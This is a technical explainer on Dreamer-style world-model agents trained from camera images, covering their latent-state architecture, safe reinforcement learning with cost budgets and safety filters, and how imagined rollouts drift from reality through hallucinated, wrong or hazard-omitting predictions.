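# Imagination drift in latent world-model agents trained from pixels

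## How a Dreamer-style agent learns from imagined futures

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's situation changes with its actions. The model generates imagined futures, and the agent can use these instead of real experience to improve its behaviour. The Dreamer family of agents, which Danijar Hafner and collaborators have developed since 2019, does this with camera images as input. These agents have learned to walk simulated robots, play Atari games and find diamonds in Minecraft. Imagination drift is the difference between the futures the model predicts and the futures that would really follow from the same start under the same actions or policy. It matters most when the agent has to avoid doing harm, because training then relies on the model to predict accidents as well as successes.

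Dreamer-style agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns good behaviour by trial and error. At every time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which is trained to earn a large total reward over time. Training in the real world takes a great many trials, and some of a robot's trials end in a collision. With a world model, the agent can do most of its practice in imagined futures instead.

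*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, the first agent in the line that led to Dreamer. PlaNet learned a compact model of its environment from images and then, at every step, searched through candidate action sequences inside that model. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which replaced the search with a learned policy. The third version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), handles more than 150 tasks with one fixed set of settings.

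### From an image to a latent state

A small wheeled robot, for example, might have to reach a marked goal without hitting obstacles, using only a camera. At time $t$ the camera produces an image $x_t$. At the first Dreamer's resolution of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, each image consists of 12,288 numbers, most of them about floor and wall. A single image also leaves out information the robot needs, such as its own speed or the position of an obstacle that has just passed out of view. In one of PlaNet's test tasks, the camera is fixed and the cart the agent controls can roll out of the frame.

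The model has to compress images and remember history. PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) for this purpose, and Dreamer kept it through version 3. The RSSM summarises images and history in a latent state with two parts, a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random code $z_t$.

The memory comes first. Before the new image enters, a recurrent network computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

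from the old memory, the old code and the last action. From $h_t$ alone, a small network then outputs a probability distribution over what the new code will be. This distribution is the prior, $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. The encoder, a convolutional network, combines $h_t$ with the actual image and outputs a second distribution over the same code, the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. Suppose the robot has just turned left with a pillar ahead of it. A good prior spreads its probability over codes that stand for a pillar somewhere to the right, and the posterior narrows this to the place where the camera shows it. The model draws $z_t$ from the posterior, and the pair $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state.

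The two-part design came out of experiments with PlaNet. Hafner and colleagues argued that a purely deterministic state cannot represent several possible futures, and that a planner can easily exploit errors in the single future it predicts. A purely random state makes it hard to carry information across many steps. The network could in theory learn to remove the noise from the information it needs to remember, but training may never find that solution. PlaNet also passes all information about the image through the sampling of $z_t$, so that there is no deterministic shortcut from the input to its reconstruction.

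In the first Dreamer, the code is a 30-dimensional Gaussian variable. From version 2 on, it consists of categorical variables, each taking one value from a fixed list. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) restored the Gaussian code in an ablation, and performance dropped substantially on many of the games, though with only two runs per setting. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior, so that no value has zero probability.

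*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reduces a wide range of designs to the same four parts: a recurrent update, an encoder, a latent dynamics model and a decoder. The decoder turns the latent state back into an image. Small networks called heads each predict one quantity from the latent state. The reward head predicts the reward, and the continue head predicts whether the episode continues.

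An agent that must avoid harm needs another head. Cost is a signal, separate from reward, that marks harm or the violation of a constraint, for instance a collision. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, extended DreamerV3 with a cost head, which predicts this signal from $s_t$. Only some of the parts run during imagination, when the camera images stop:

| Part | Input | Output | Runs in imagination? |
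|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | $h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}$ | $h_t$ | Yes |
| Encoder (posterior) | $h_t$ and image $x_t$ | $z_t$ | Only to produce the starting state |
| Dynamics predictor (prior) | $h_t$ | $\hat z_t$ | Yes |
| Reward, continue and cost heads | latent state | reward, continuation, cost | Yes |
| Decoder | latent state | reconstructed image | No |

### The training objective

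The agent stores its real experience in a replay buffer and trains all these parts together on sequences from it. For DreamerV3, with $k_t$ for the flag that marks whether the episode continues, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \right)$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(k_t \mid s_t)$$

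$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\right).$$

Each $-\ln p$ term is small when the network gave high probability to what actually happened. The first term penalises poor image reconstruction. In PlaNet, whose decoder outputs the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian, this term equals the squared pixel error up to a constant. The second term penalises wrong reward predictions, and the third penalises wrong predictions of when an episode ends. SafeDreamer adds a fourth $-\ln p$ term for the cost.

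The other two losses tie the prior to the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the posterior puts weight on codes that the prior considered unlikely. It measures how much the image added to what the memory could already predict. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) treats its argument as a constant, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves only the prior towards the posterior, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves only the posterior towards the prior. The first pull teaches the model to predict. The second makes the codes easier to predict, and it has a tenth of the weight, since a model could otherwise make prediction trivial by storing nothing about the image. The floor of 1 nat, about 1.44 bits, guards against the same failure: once the divergence falls below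 it, these terms stop pulling and training concentrates on reconstruction and the heads. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that this treatment of the KL terms contributed more to DreamerV3's performance than any of its other stabilising techniques.

The KL penalty also encourages the model to retain information in memory over long stretches. As the derivation of the first Dreamer shows, the penalty increases with every bit of information the model takes from the current image, so the model can reconstruct that image with the smallest penalty by relying on earlier images as far as possible.

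Dreamer-style agents learn their latent state mainly by reconstructing images. When Hafner and colleagues trained the first Dreamer's latent state on reward prediction alone, the agent did not learn its tasks adequately. A contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each latent state with its own image among several, solved about half of the tasks, and pixel reconstruction did best on most. DreamerV3's performance also depends mostly on the reconstruction signal, while rewards and values shape its latent state less.

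The objective scores predictions one step at a time. Each prior starts from a latent state just updated with a real image, and the training signal for the random path never passes through several consecutive predictions, even though the agent imagines futures by chaining predictions together.

### Learning inside the imagined rollout

Two more networks, the actor and the critic, learn the behaviour. The actor is the policy, which outputs a distribution over actions for a given latent state. The critic estimates the return from that state under the current policy. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted.

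To start an imagined rollout, the agent runs the encoder over sequences from the replay buffer, which yields posterior latent states. From each of these states, the actor samples an action, the recurrent network updates the memory, and the prior supplies the next code in place of the missing posterior. The heads predict reward and continuation for the new state, the actor samples another action, and the loop repeats with the model's own output as input. DreamerV3 uses rollouts of 16 steps. SafeDreamer uses 15, as did the first Dreamer on its continuous control tasks.

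The rollouts a Dreamer-style agent learns from are closed-loop, since the policy chooses each action from the current imagined state. An open-loop rollout follows an action sequence fixed in advance. The video predictions in the DreamerV3 paper are open-loop. The model receives 5 images and the full list of actions, then predicts 45 frames without further images.

Sixteen steps are few. With DreamerV3's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.997$, less than 5% of the discounted value of a steady, unending stream of rewards falls within them. The critic has to supply the rest, and the λ-return combines its estimates with the predicted rewards:

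$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma k_t \left( (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda \right), \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T,$$

where $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state and $T$ is the last step. If $\lambda$ is 0, the return consists of one predicted reward plus the critic's opinion of what follows. If $\lambda$ is 1, it adds up all predicted rewards to the end of the rollout and consults the critic only there. The first Dreamer set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which leans heavily towards the predicted rewards while limiting the noise of long sums. A continue flag of zero cuts off everything after it, so an imagined death or crash that ends the episode forfeits all later reward.

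The critic trains to predict these λ-returns. In DreamerV3 it also trains on real reward sequences from the replay buffer, with a weight of 0.3, against 1 for imagined sequences. The actor trains to make actions more likely when their λ-return is above the critic's estimate and less likely when it is below, with a small bonus for varied choices. The first Dreamer instead sent gradients from the value estimates back through the learned dynamics into the actor. It held the world model fixed during this step, so the agent could not raise its imagined score by altering the model.

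The actor and critic receive latent states, never decoded images. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 optimises its policy on sequences of latent states instead of pixel observations. The decoder is used earlier, when the world model is trained, to force the latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the image. Research papers show pictures of imagined scenes only for human readers. When the agent acts in the world, the encoder turns each camera image into a posterior latent state, and the actor picks an action from it with no further lookahead. An obstacle can influence what the policy learns only if the latent state records it and the heads respond to it.

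### A budget for harm

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the designer then has to guess how much reward a collision should cancel. Safe reinforcement learning usually states the limit directly, as a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi\; J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b.$$

$J^R$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy, $J^C$ is the same sum for costs, and $b$ is the budget. SafeDreamer estimates both sums from trajectories in which the learned model generates every transition after the starting state. The policy therefore satisfies the constraint on imagined trajectories, and this carries over to the real environment only as far as the imagined costs are accurate.

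A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_p \ge 0$, unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the λ-return, turns this into a problem without a constraint:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda_p \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda_p \left( J^C(\pi) - b \right).$$

The multiplier acts as a price on cost, and training adjusts it. Huang and colleagues compute a cost return $C^\lambda$ by the same kind of recursion as the λ-return, with predicted costs and a separate cost critic. They then update the price by

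$$\lambda_p \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_p + \mu\,(C^\lambda - b)\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a step size that never decreases during training. Say the budget is 2, the price stands at 0.5 and $\mu$ is 1. An imagined cost return of 5 lifts the price to 3.5, and the actor gives up more reward to avoid cost. If the cost return then falls to 1, the price comes down to 2.5, and it keeps falling towards zero for as long as the imagined cost stays under budget. The actor's loss also contains a quadratic penalty on the excess, which makes large overruns disproportionately expensive.

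This update belongs to the SafeDreamer variant that trains an actor in imagination. Another variant plans online. At each step it samples action sequences, rolls them out in the model and estimates their reward and cost. When enough of them stay within the cost budget, it picks the best of those by reward minus the multiplier times cost. Otherwise it looks for the lowest cost. It then executes the first action and plans again. This variant updates the multiplier using the cost the agent actually incurred in each episode. If the cost head misses collisions, the multiplier can fall in the first variant, while in the second the real collisions still raise it. However, the second variant still ranks individual plans by predicted cost.

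### The latent safety filter

A policy can meet a budget on expected cost and still occasionally fail badly, because the budget limits only the average. Latent safety filters, introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), are stricter and aim to keep the system from passing the point after which failure is unavoidable. The filter monitors a separate task policy, which may be a trained network or a person with a remote control, and replaces any action that it predicts would lead past that point.

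Building the filter starts with a failure classifier, which is the filter's version of a cost head. The classifier assigns each latent state $z$ (in an RSSM, memory and code together) a margin $\ell(z)$, positive for safe states and negative for failures, and is trained on images labelled safe or failure. On its own, it detects failures too late to prevent them. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. During a clumsy attempt, the classifier detected failure only at step 28, when the other blocks had fallen, whereas the filter's value function flagged the state at step 14, as they began to tip.

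That value function solves the discounted safety Bellman equation:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{ \ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\hat z' \sim p(\cdot \mid z, a)}\left[ V(\hat z') \right] \right\}.$$

The inner maximum selects the action with the highest expected value over the next latent states that the prior predicts. The minimum then takes the lower of that value and the current margin. With repeated updates, $V$ comes to measure the lowest margin on the safest available path. A path with margins of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6 therefore fails because of its one negative margin, whereas in a sum of rewards or costs, a good stretch can offset a bad one. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, blends in the current margin, so that repeated updates converge to a single solution if the margin and the dynamics are bounded.

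At run time the filter takes the action $a_t$ that the task policy proposes, predicts one step ahead to $\hat z_{t+1}$, and applies the rule

$$a_t^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \epsilon \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is the policy that maximises $V$. In theory a threshold of $\epsilon = 0$ is enough. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on a real robot arm, to leave room for numerical error and delay.

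The latent space has too many dimensions (544 in one RSSM experiment) for an exact solution, so they approximated $V$ and $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. In their vehicle experiment, they started each rollout from an encoded real observation and stopped it after 25 steps to keep it from straying too far from the training data. Even with a perfect solution, the filter's assurances would reach no further than what the world model and the classifier had learned from their training data.

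### Newer designs

Several current models replace parts of this design. TransDreamer and STORM, both listed in the overview of the field in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), use transformers instead of the recurrent network, and *MuDreamer* (2024) omits pixel reconstruction. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses a tokenizer to compress the video frames and a transformer to predict the next frame's representation by removing noise from it in four passes. It has no RSSM and no KL term between prior and posterior. For the real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues used a model that predicts the features of DINOv2, a frozen, pretrained vision network. The model's transitions are deterministic, so the expectation in the safety equation drops out.

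The rest of the account applies to these models with little change. They still encode real observations into a latent state, can take their own predictions as input during a rollout, and use heads or classifiers to predict reward or failure. Dreamer 4 also keeps the λ-return, but its actor update uses only the sign of each action's advantage over the critic's estimate. In designs without a strict posterior and prior, the representation encoded from a real frame serves as the posterior and the predicted representation serves as the prior.

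## What it means for imagination to drift

An imagined rollout starts from an encoded state, and from then on it and the real environment evolve separately. The gap between them depends on what they share at the start and which features of the future one compares.

Let $w$ be the physical situation at the start, $\pi$ the policy, and $Y$ a description of the next $H$ steps. $Y$ could be the robot's path, the sequence of latent states, or simply whether the robot hits something. If the robot acts in the world, $Y$ follows a distribution $P_{\text{real}}$, since the world may contain chance. If the model encodes the images that led up to $w$ and imagines the rest, $Y$ follows a distribution $P_{\text{img}}$. Imagination drift is the disagreement between these two distributions, and the total variation distance is one way to put a number on it:

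$$D_Y = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| P_{\text{real}}(y \mid w, \pi) - P_{\text{img}}(y \mid w, \pi) \right|.$$

$D_Y$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. For an open-loop rollout, the same fixed action sequence replaces $\pi$ on both sides.

### Why a single run cannot show drift

Suppose an obstacle in front of the robot is about to roll one metre to the left or right, each with probability ½, and nothing in the situation can be used to predict which. An exact model also gives each side probability ½. In a single imagined future drawn from this model, the obstacle ends up on the opposite side from where it really goes half the time, even though $D_Y$ is zero and there is no drift.

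A bad model that always predicts "left" also disagrees with the real run half the time. The rate of disagreement is ½ whatever odds the model gives, so it doesn't measure the model's quality. $D_Y$ does distinguish the bad model from the good one, since it is ½ for the bad model. An agent trained on the bad model would learn to pass on the right, where the model predicts no collisions but the agent would actually collide half the time.

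A wrong model can even have a lower average prediction error than the exact one. Suppose the obstacle is equally likely to be at −1 or +1. A sample from the exact model has a squared error of 0 or 4, which averages 2. A model that always places the obstacle at 0, straight ahead, has a squared error of 1 every time, even though the obstacle is never there.

A model has to get the probabilities right for whole futures as well as for each step. If the obstacle keeps rolling the way it started, the real two-step futures are left-left and right-right. A model that picks a side independently at each step has the correct probabilities at each step, but in half of its rollouts the obstacle jumps across the robot's path. Its $D_Y$ over two-step futures is ½.

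Closed-loop rollouts are harder to compare with reality because the policy reacts to what the model imagines. Suppose an obstacle could roll either way, and the policy steers right because the imagined obstacle rolls left. Replaying those steering commands in the real world causes a crash whenever the real obstacle rolls right, even if the model is exact. A fair comparison lets the same policy react to the real obstacle. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic simulator, where each action sequence has only one real future. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, could therefore replay imagined action sequences in simulated control tasks and compare the predicted body positions with the true ones.

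Hiremath (2026) uses "imagination drift" more narrowly in *GIRL*, a paper on a modified Dreamer-style agent. There it means small errors that accumulate and push imagined states off the data manifold, and the drift at each step is defined as the KL divergence from posterior to prior. Real randomness raises this divergence just as model error does, so the measured drift can be above zero even when the model is exact. In the obstacle example, an exact model's prior gives each side probability ½, the camera then shows which side it was, and the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats every time.

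### Three faults in an imagined future

Even with the right comparison, a check that detects one kind of error in an imagined future may miss another, so it helps to know which kinds can occur.

An off-support state is an imagined latent state unlike any that real images produced in training. The cost head has never received such an input, so its output there is little more than a guess. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows an example in rollouts of a simulated swimmer, where a discriminator cuts off imagination once it classifies the states as unreliable. The decoded frames after the cut are visibly worse than those before it. The share of the rollout kept ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the starting state.

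A prediction can fall outside the support of the training data without having drifted, because drift is a departure from what would happen in the world. For example, if the training data contains no crashes, an accurate prediction of the agent's first crash would be off-support but still correct.

A wrong successor is a familiar latent state that could not follow from the current state and action. For example, a robot drives at a pillar, but the model imagines the next state that an empty corridor would produce. Every downstream network handles that state well because it was trained on thousands like it. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) produced this error by training a DreamerV3 model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then adding a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The model keeps predicting the old speed, so each imagined position looks ordinary,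 but the real car is closer to the obstacle than the model predicts. Berger and colleagues found something similar without changing the environment. RSSM rollouts from unusual starting states returned to familiar latent regions while their error in body position grew.

The third fault is an omitted hazard. Here the imagined future is correct in everything the latent state holds, and the latent state holds nothing about the danger. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a pure example. The physical state has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the encoder keeps only $x_1$. The system is safe as long as

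$$h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2 \ge 0, \qquad \ell > 0.$$

The controller applies no input, $x_1$ stays at 0, and any positive $x_2$ grows exponentially. If $x_2$ starts at 0, $h$ stays at 1. If $x_2$ starts at 0.01, with $\ell = 1$ and a growth rate of 1, $h = 1 - 0.01e^t$ and the system becomes unsafe at $t = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$. In both cases the latent state stays at 0, and the latent model predicts it without error. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one.

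In this example, whether there is any drift depends on the choice of $Y$. If $Y$ is the sequence of latent states, $D_Y$ is zero. If $Y$ is whether the system becomes unsafe, and the model predicts "no", then $D_Y$ is 1 for the second starting point. For an agent that must avoid harm, $Y$ has to include the harm, because a comparison made entirely in latent space can show zero drift for a model that predicts none of the accidents. Hiremath's KL term also misses this failure, because the posterior and the prior do not differ on a hazard that neither represents.

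Learned encoders do this too. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a ball through a maze that contained one movable block. They rendered 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, velocity and action but with the block in different places, so that the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The planner's latent states for the two scenes in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those for hazardous scenes from different pairs. A filter using these states classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs, rejecting the action in 484 and accepting it in 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair.

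A fiber is the set of physical states that an encoder maps to one latent state. Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe from some of its states and hazardous from others. A classifier that takes only the latent state and action as input cannot be right for every state in a contaminated fiber. The block was visible in the images, so a second encoder could recover it, and the one they trained on safety labels largely did. If the camera had not shown the block at all, no encoder could have helped. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the term estimation gap for cases like this, where observations do not reveal whether a constraint is being violated.

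This scheme doesn't cover drift in which a model assigns the wrong probabilities to possible futures. The model that always predicts "left" produces familiar states that really can follow, and its latent state may record the obstacle perfectly. Its error can't be detected from a single imagined future. This could matter a great deal for rare accidents. A model that imagines a collision in one rollout out of a thousand, when the real rate is one in fifty, underestimates the collision rate even though every event it imagines is possible.

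### Reachable states and latent hallucination

Several recent papers call errors of this kind "hallucination". *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026), which presents a method for detecting and correcting them in a frozen world model, gives the most exact definition. Let $R(z_t, a_t)$ be the set of latent states that the real environment could reach from $z_t$ in one step under action $a_t$. A predicted state $\hat z_{t+1}$ is a hallucination if it lies outside this set, meaning it has negligible probability under the true transition, "regardless of its prediction error".

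Under that last clause, the obstacle placed straight ahead is a hallucination and the sample that landed on the wrong side is not, even though the wrong-side sample has the larger error. Alrasheed and colleagues could not observe the reachable sets, so they used prediction error as a stand-in. Their two navigation environments are deterministic, so $R(z_t, a_t)$ is essentially a single point. They note that in a random environment, this substitute would count valid alternative futures as errors.

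They divide hallucinations into two types. A prediction outside $R(z_t)$ is an unreachable state, which no action could have produced, such as an agent on the far side of a solid wall. A prediction inside $R(z_t)$ but outside $R(z_t, a_t)$ is an incorrect action outcome, such as when the robot brakes but the model predicts the state that would have followed from accelerating.

For rollouts, the definition uses the set $R_k$ of states reachable after $k$ steps of the given action sequence. A rollout is free of hallucination if its $k$-th state lies in $R_k$ for every $k$. Taken literally, this definition allows the obstacle to jump from left to right, because left is reachable at step one and right at step two. The product of one-step transition probabilities, which the paper also gives, would reveal the jump.

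Hallucination in this sense is narrower than drift. It concerns which futures are possible, so the model that always predicts "left" never hallucinates. And because $R(z_t, a_t)$ consists of latent states, it can contain a prediction that leaves out the hazard.

### Errors by stage of the pipeline

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, sort errors by the part of the model that produces them. They trained a world model based on the Dreamer 4 design and use "hallucination" for output that looks fluent and plausible but departs from reality. This is nearly the opposite of Hiremath's emphasis, since a visibly incoherent frame would hardly count as a hallucination.

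Perceptual hallucination arises in the encoder and decoder. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, they may reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. The error is present at horizon zero, before the model has predicted anything, and the dynamics model then makes its predictions from the wrong maze.

Action-marginalised hallucination occurs when the dynamics model's predicted next state hardly depends on the action. The model has in effect learned $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$, an average over the actions in the data. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling the actions within a batch and checking whether the prediction error rises. This failure would be severe for a safety filter, because the model would predict almost the same outcome for braking and driving on.

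Scene-diverging hallucination appears over several steps when the rollout contains a physically implausible event. One example is a Pong ball that teleports back into play after a point.

| Category | Off-support state? | Wrong successor? | Omitted hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable state (Alrasheed and colleagues) | Sometimes | Yes, if the state is familiar from elsewhere | No |
| Incorrect action outcome (Alrasheed and colleagues) | Only if training never covered that outcome | Usually | No |
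| Perceptual (Hansen and Wang) | No, the scene is a familiar one | Not quite: the state is wrong before any transition | Partly: the real walls are missing |
| Action-marginalised (Hansen and Wang) | Possible, if outcomes blur together | Often | No |
| Scene-diverging (Hansen and Wang) | Possible | Yes, as with the Pong ball | No |

The perceptual mode is harder to classify as drift because the latent state is already wrong before the model predicts a successor. An omitted hazard leaves something out of the latent state, whereas here the latent state contains a false wall. This still counts as drift because the definition starts from the physical situation $w$, and the real maze has different walls. If the definition started from the latent state, a model could encode every scene incorrectly and show no drift.

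The last column is nearly empty because both schemes cover errors in the prediction, while an omitted hazard results from what the encoder discarded. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering this case by separating task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

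### Realistic images and missing hazards

A rollout can get every pixel right except for one small missing pillar. In a 64 by 64 image, a pillar of 4 by 4 pixels covers 0.4% of the area. If its colour values differ from the floor's by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving it out gives a mean squared error of about 0.001. A rollout that keeps the pillar but makes the whole scene 0.05 too bright has an error of 0.0025. By this measure, the brighter rollout is two and a half times worse, even though it is harmless and the missing pillar leads the robot into a collision. *AnyGoal* (2026) argues for reporting planning success alongside rollout error because low error in a generative model can hide small changes that are critical to the task.

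This rollout stays on the manifold of real observations, which is roughly the set of images, or latent states, that the real world can produce, because an empty corridor is in that set. The usual description of drift, that imagination leaves the manifold, therefore does not apply. The fault is a wrong successor if the latent state recorded the pillar at the start and lost it on the way, or an omission if the latent state never recorded it. One can tell which by encoding the real image from the later time step and testing whether the resulting latent state contains the pillar. The rollout does not pass through a strange state in either case, so a detector of strange states would not flag it. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes hallucinations lie off the manifold, and that this assumption may fail for models whose errors stay close to the manifold.

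A realistic decoded image is also weak evidence because the decoder is itself a trained network, so its output reflects its own training as well as the latent state. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports on a decoder trained afterwards on a frozen world model. In a block-lifting task, irrelevant blocks were either missing from the decoded frames or in the wrong place, and the paper attributes the misplaced ones to decoder hallucination. A block in the decoded image may therefore be absent from the latent state. In a second task, pushing a T-shaped block, the irrelevant objects were almost entirely absent from the imagined frames. The paper treats this as a strength, which is reasonable when the objects are distractions, but if one of them were an obstacle, the imagined frames would omit a hazard.

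Images can also look better while the prediction gets worse. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) follows the same T-shaped block in a model with weights compressed to four bits. Between the first and fifth predicted steps, the decoded shape became more coherent, but its position and orientation stayed wrong, and the pixel error against the recorded future rose from 0.0036 to 0.0060.

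A recognisable image establishes little about the latent state it was decoded from. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trained a decoder on a frozen world model whose planner was failing, and found that the predicted latent states still decoded into plausible scenes with high similarity scores. The paper concludes that the latent states had not lost their visual content altogether, and looks for the cause of the failure in the planning. *World-in-World* (2025), which benchmarks video-generating world models by whether agents complete tasks with them, found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success and that how well the video followed the actions mattered more.

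## Why imagined rollouts depart from the real ones

The prior learns to predict one step ahead from latent states that real images keep correcting. An imagined rollout receives no images after the start, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

Suppose the small wheeled robot is driving towards a pillar. The encoder computes the starting state from real images, and the recurrent network computes the next memory $h_1$ from it, just as in training. The prior then predicts a code $\hat z_1$ that places the pillar two centimetres too far away. In training, the posterior would replace this code with one based on the camera image. In imagination, the network computes $h_2$ from the wrong code, and the prior predicts $\hat z_2$ from $h_2$, which already contains the error. After a few more steps, the memory, the code and the policy's action may form a combination that never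 occurred in training.

The reward and cost heads have the same problem, because they are trained on posterior states but must predict from imagined ones. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes the equivalent mismatch in the decoder. PlaNet's developers considered training the decoder on rollouts too, but judged that this would take too much computation for images, and the later Dreamer papers did not return to the idea. The 1-nat floor on the KL terms in DreamerV3's objective also leaves some one-step error unpenalized.

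*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) isolates the effect of feedback in a linear system, where the next state is $Az$ plus random noise. A model that has learned $A$ exactly has the same error at every horizon if it receives the true state at each step, but its open-loop error grows with the number of steps. This growth comes from the noise and isn't drift, because a rollout that also samples the noise has the correct distribution. Feeding back only the mean produces a single averaged future, and when the dynamics are nonlinear, even the average can be wrong. Dreamer avoids this by sampling its codes, so drift in its rollouts comes from errors in the starting state or in the learned transition distribution.

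### How one-step errors compound

Let $F$ be the true transition in latent space, $F_\theta$ the learned one, and $e_k = \|\hat z_k - z_k\|$ the distance between the imagined and the real latent state after $k$ steps of the same actions. To keep the algebra simple, treat both transitions as deterministic. Adding and subtracting $F_\theta(z_k, a_k)$ gives

$$e_{k+1} \le \|F_\theta(\hat z_k, a_k) - F_\theta(z_k, a_k)\| + \|F_\theta(z_k, a_k) - F(z_k, a_k)\|.$$

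The first term is the old error after the model has transformed it. If the model never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$, this term is at most $L e_k$. The second term is the new error from this step, and $\varepsilon$ is its upper limit. Therefore

$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad e_k \le L^k e_0 + \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i.$$

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, prove this for latent world models in general. With a perfect starting state and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit on the error is:

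| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 11.8 |

At $L = 0.9$, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 0.1. At $L = 1$ they add up, and at $L = 1.2$ they grow geometrically. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. If the model has learned the physics reasonably well, the physics largely determines which case applies. Friction brings a rolling wheel to rest whatever its exact speed was, so small differences disappear. Small differences grow when a pole is balanced upright or a car is about to skid. Near a collision they can grow enormously within one step, because one of two almost identical paths may pass the pillar while the other hits it.

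Better one-step prediction helps much less when $L$ is above 1. At $L = 1.2$, reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold to 0.001 delays the error from reaching 0.72 until about step 27, instead of step 15. At $L = 1$, the same reduction would delay it from step 72 to step 720. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*. Across six checkpoints of a single training run, the one-step error fell nearly 25-fold, but the prediction 24 steps ahead never became correct, because by then the dynamics had turned chaotic.

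The recursion assumes that the imagined and real robots take the same actions. In a closed-loop rollout, the policy responds to two different states, so its actions differ too. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) derives a similar bound for a modified Dreamer-style agent and adds a term for this difference. The policy's reactions can also reduce the error. For example, a policy that always steers back to the middle of the corridor brings the imagined and real robots closer together.

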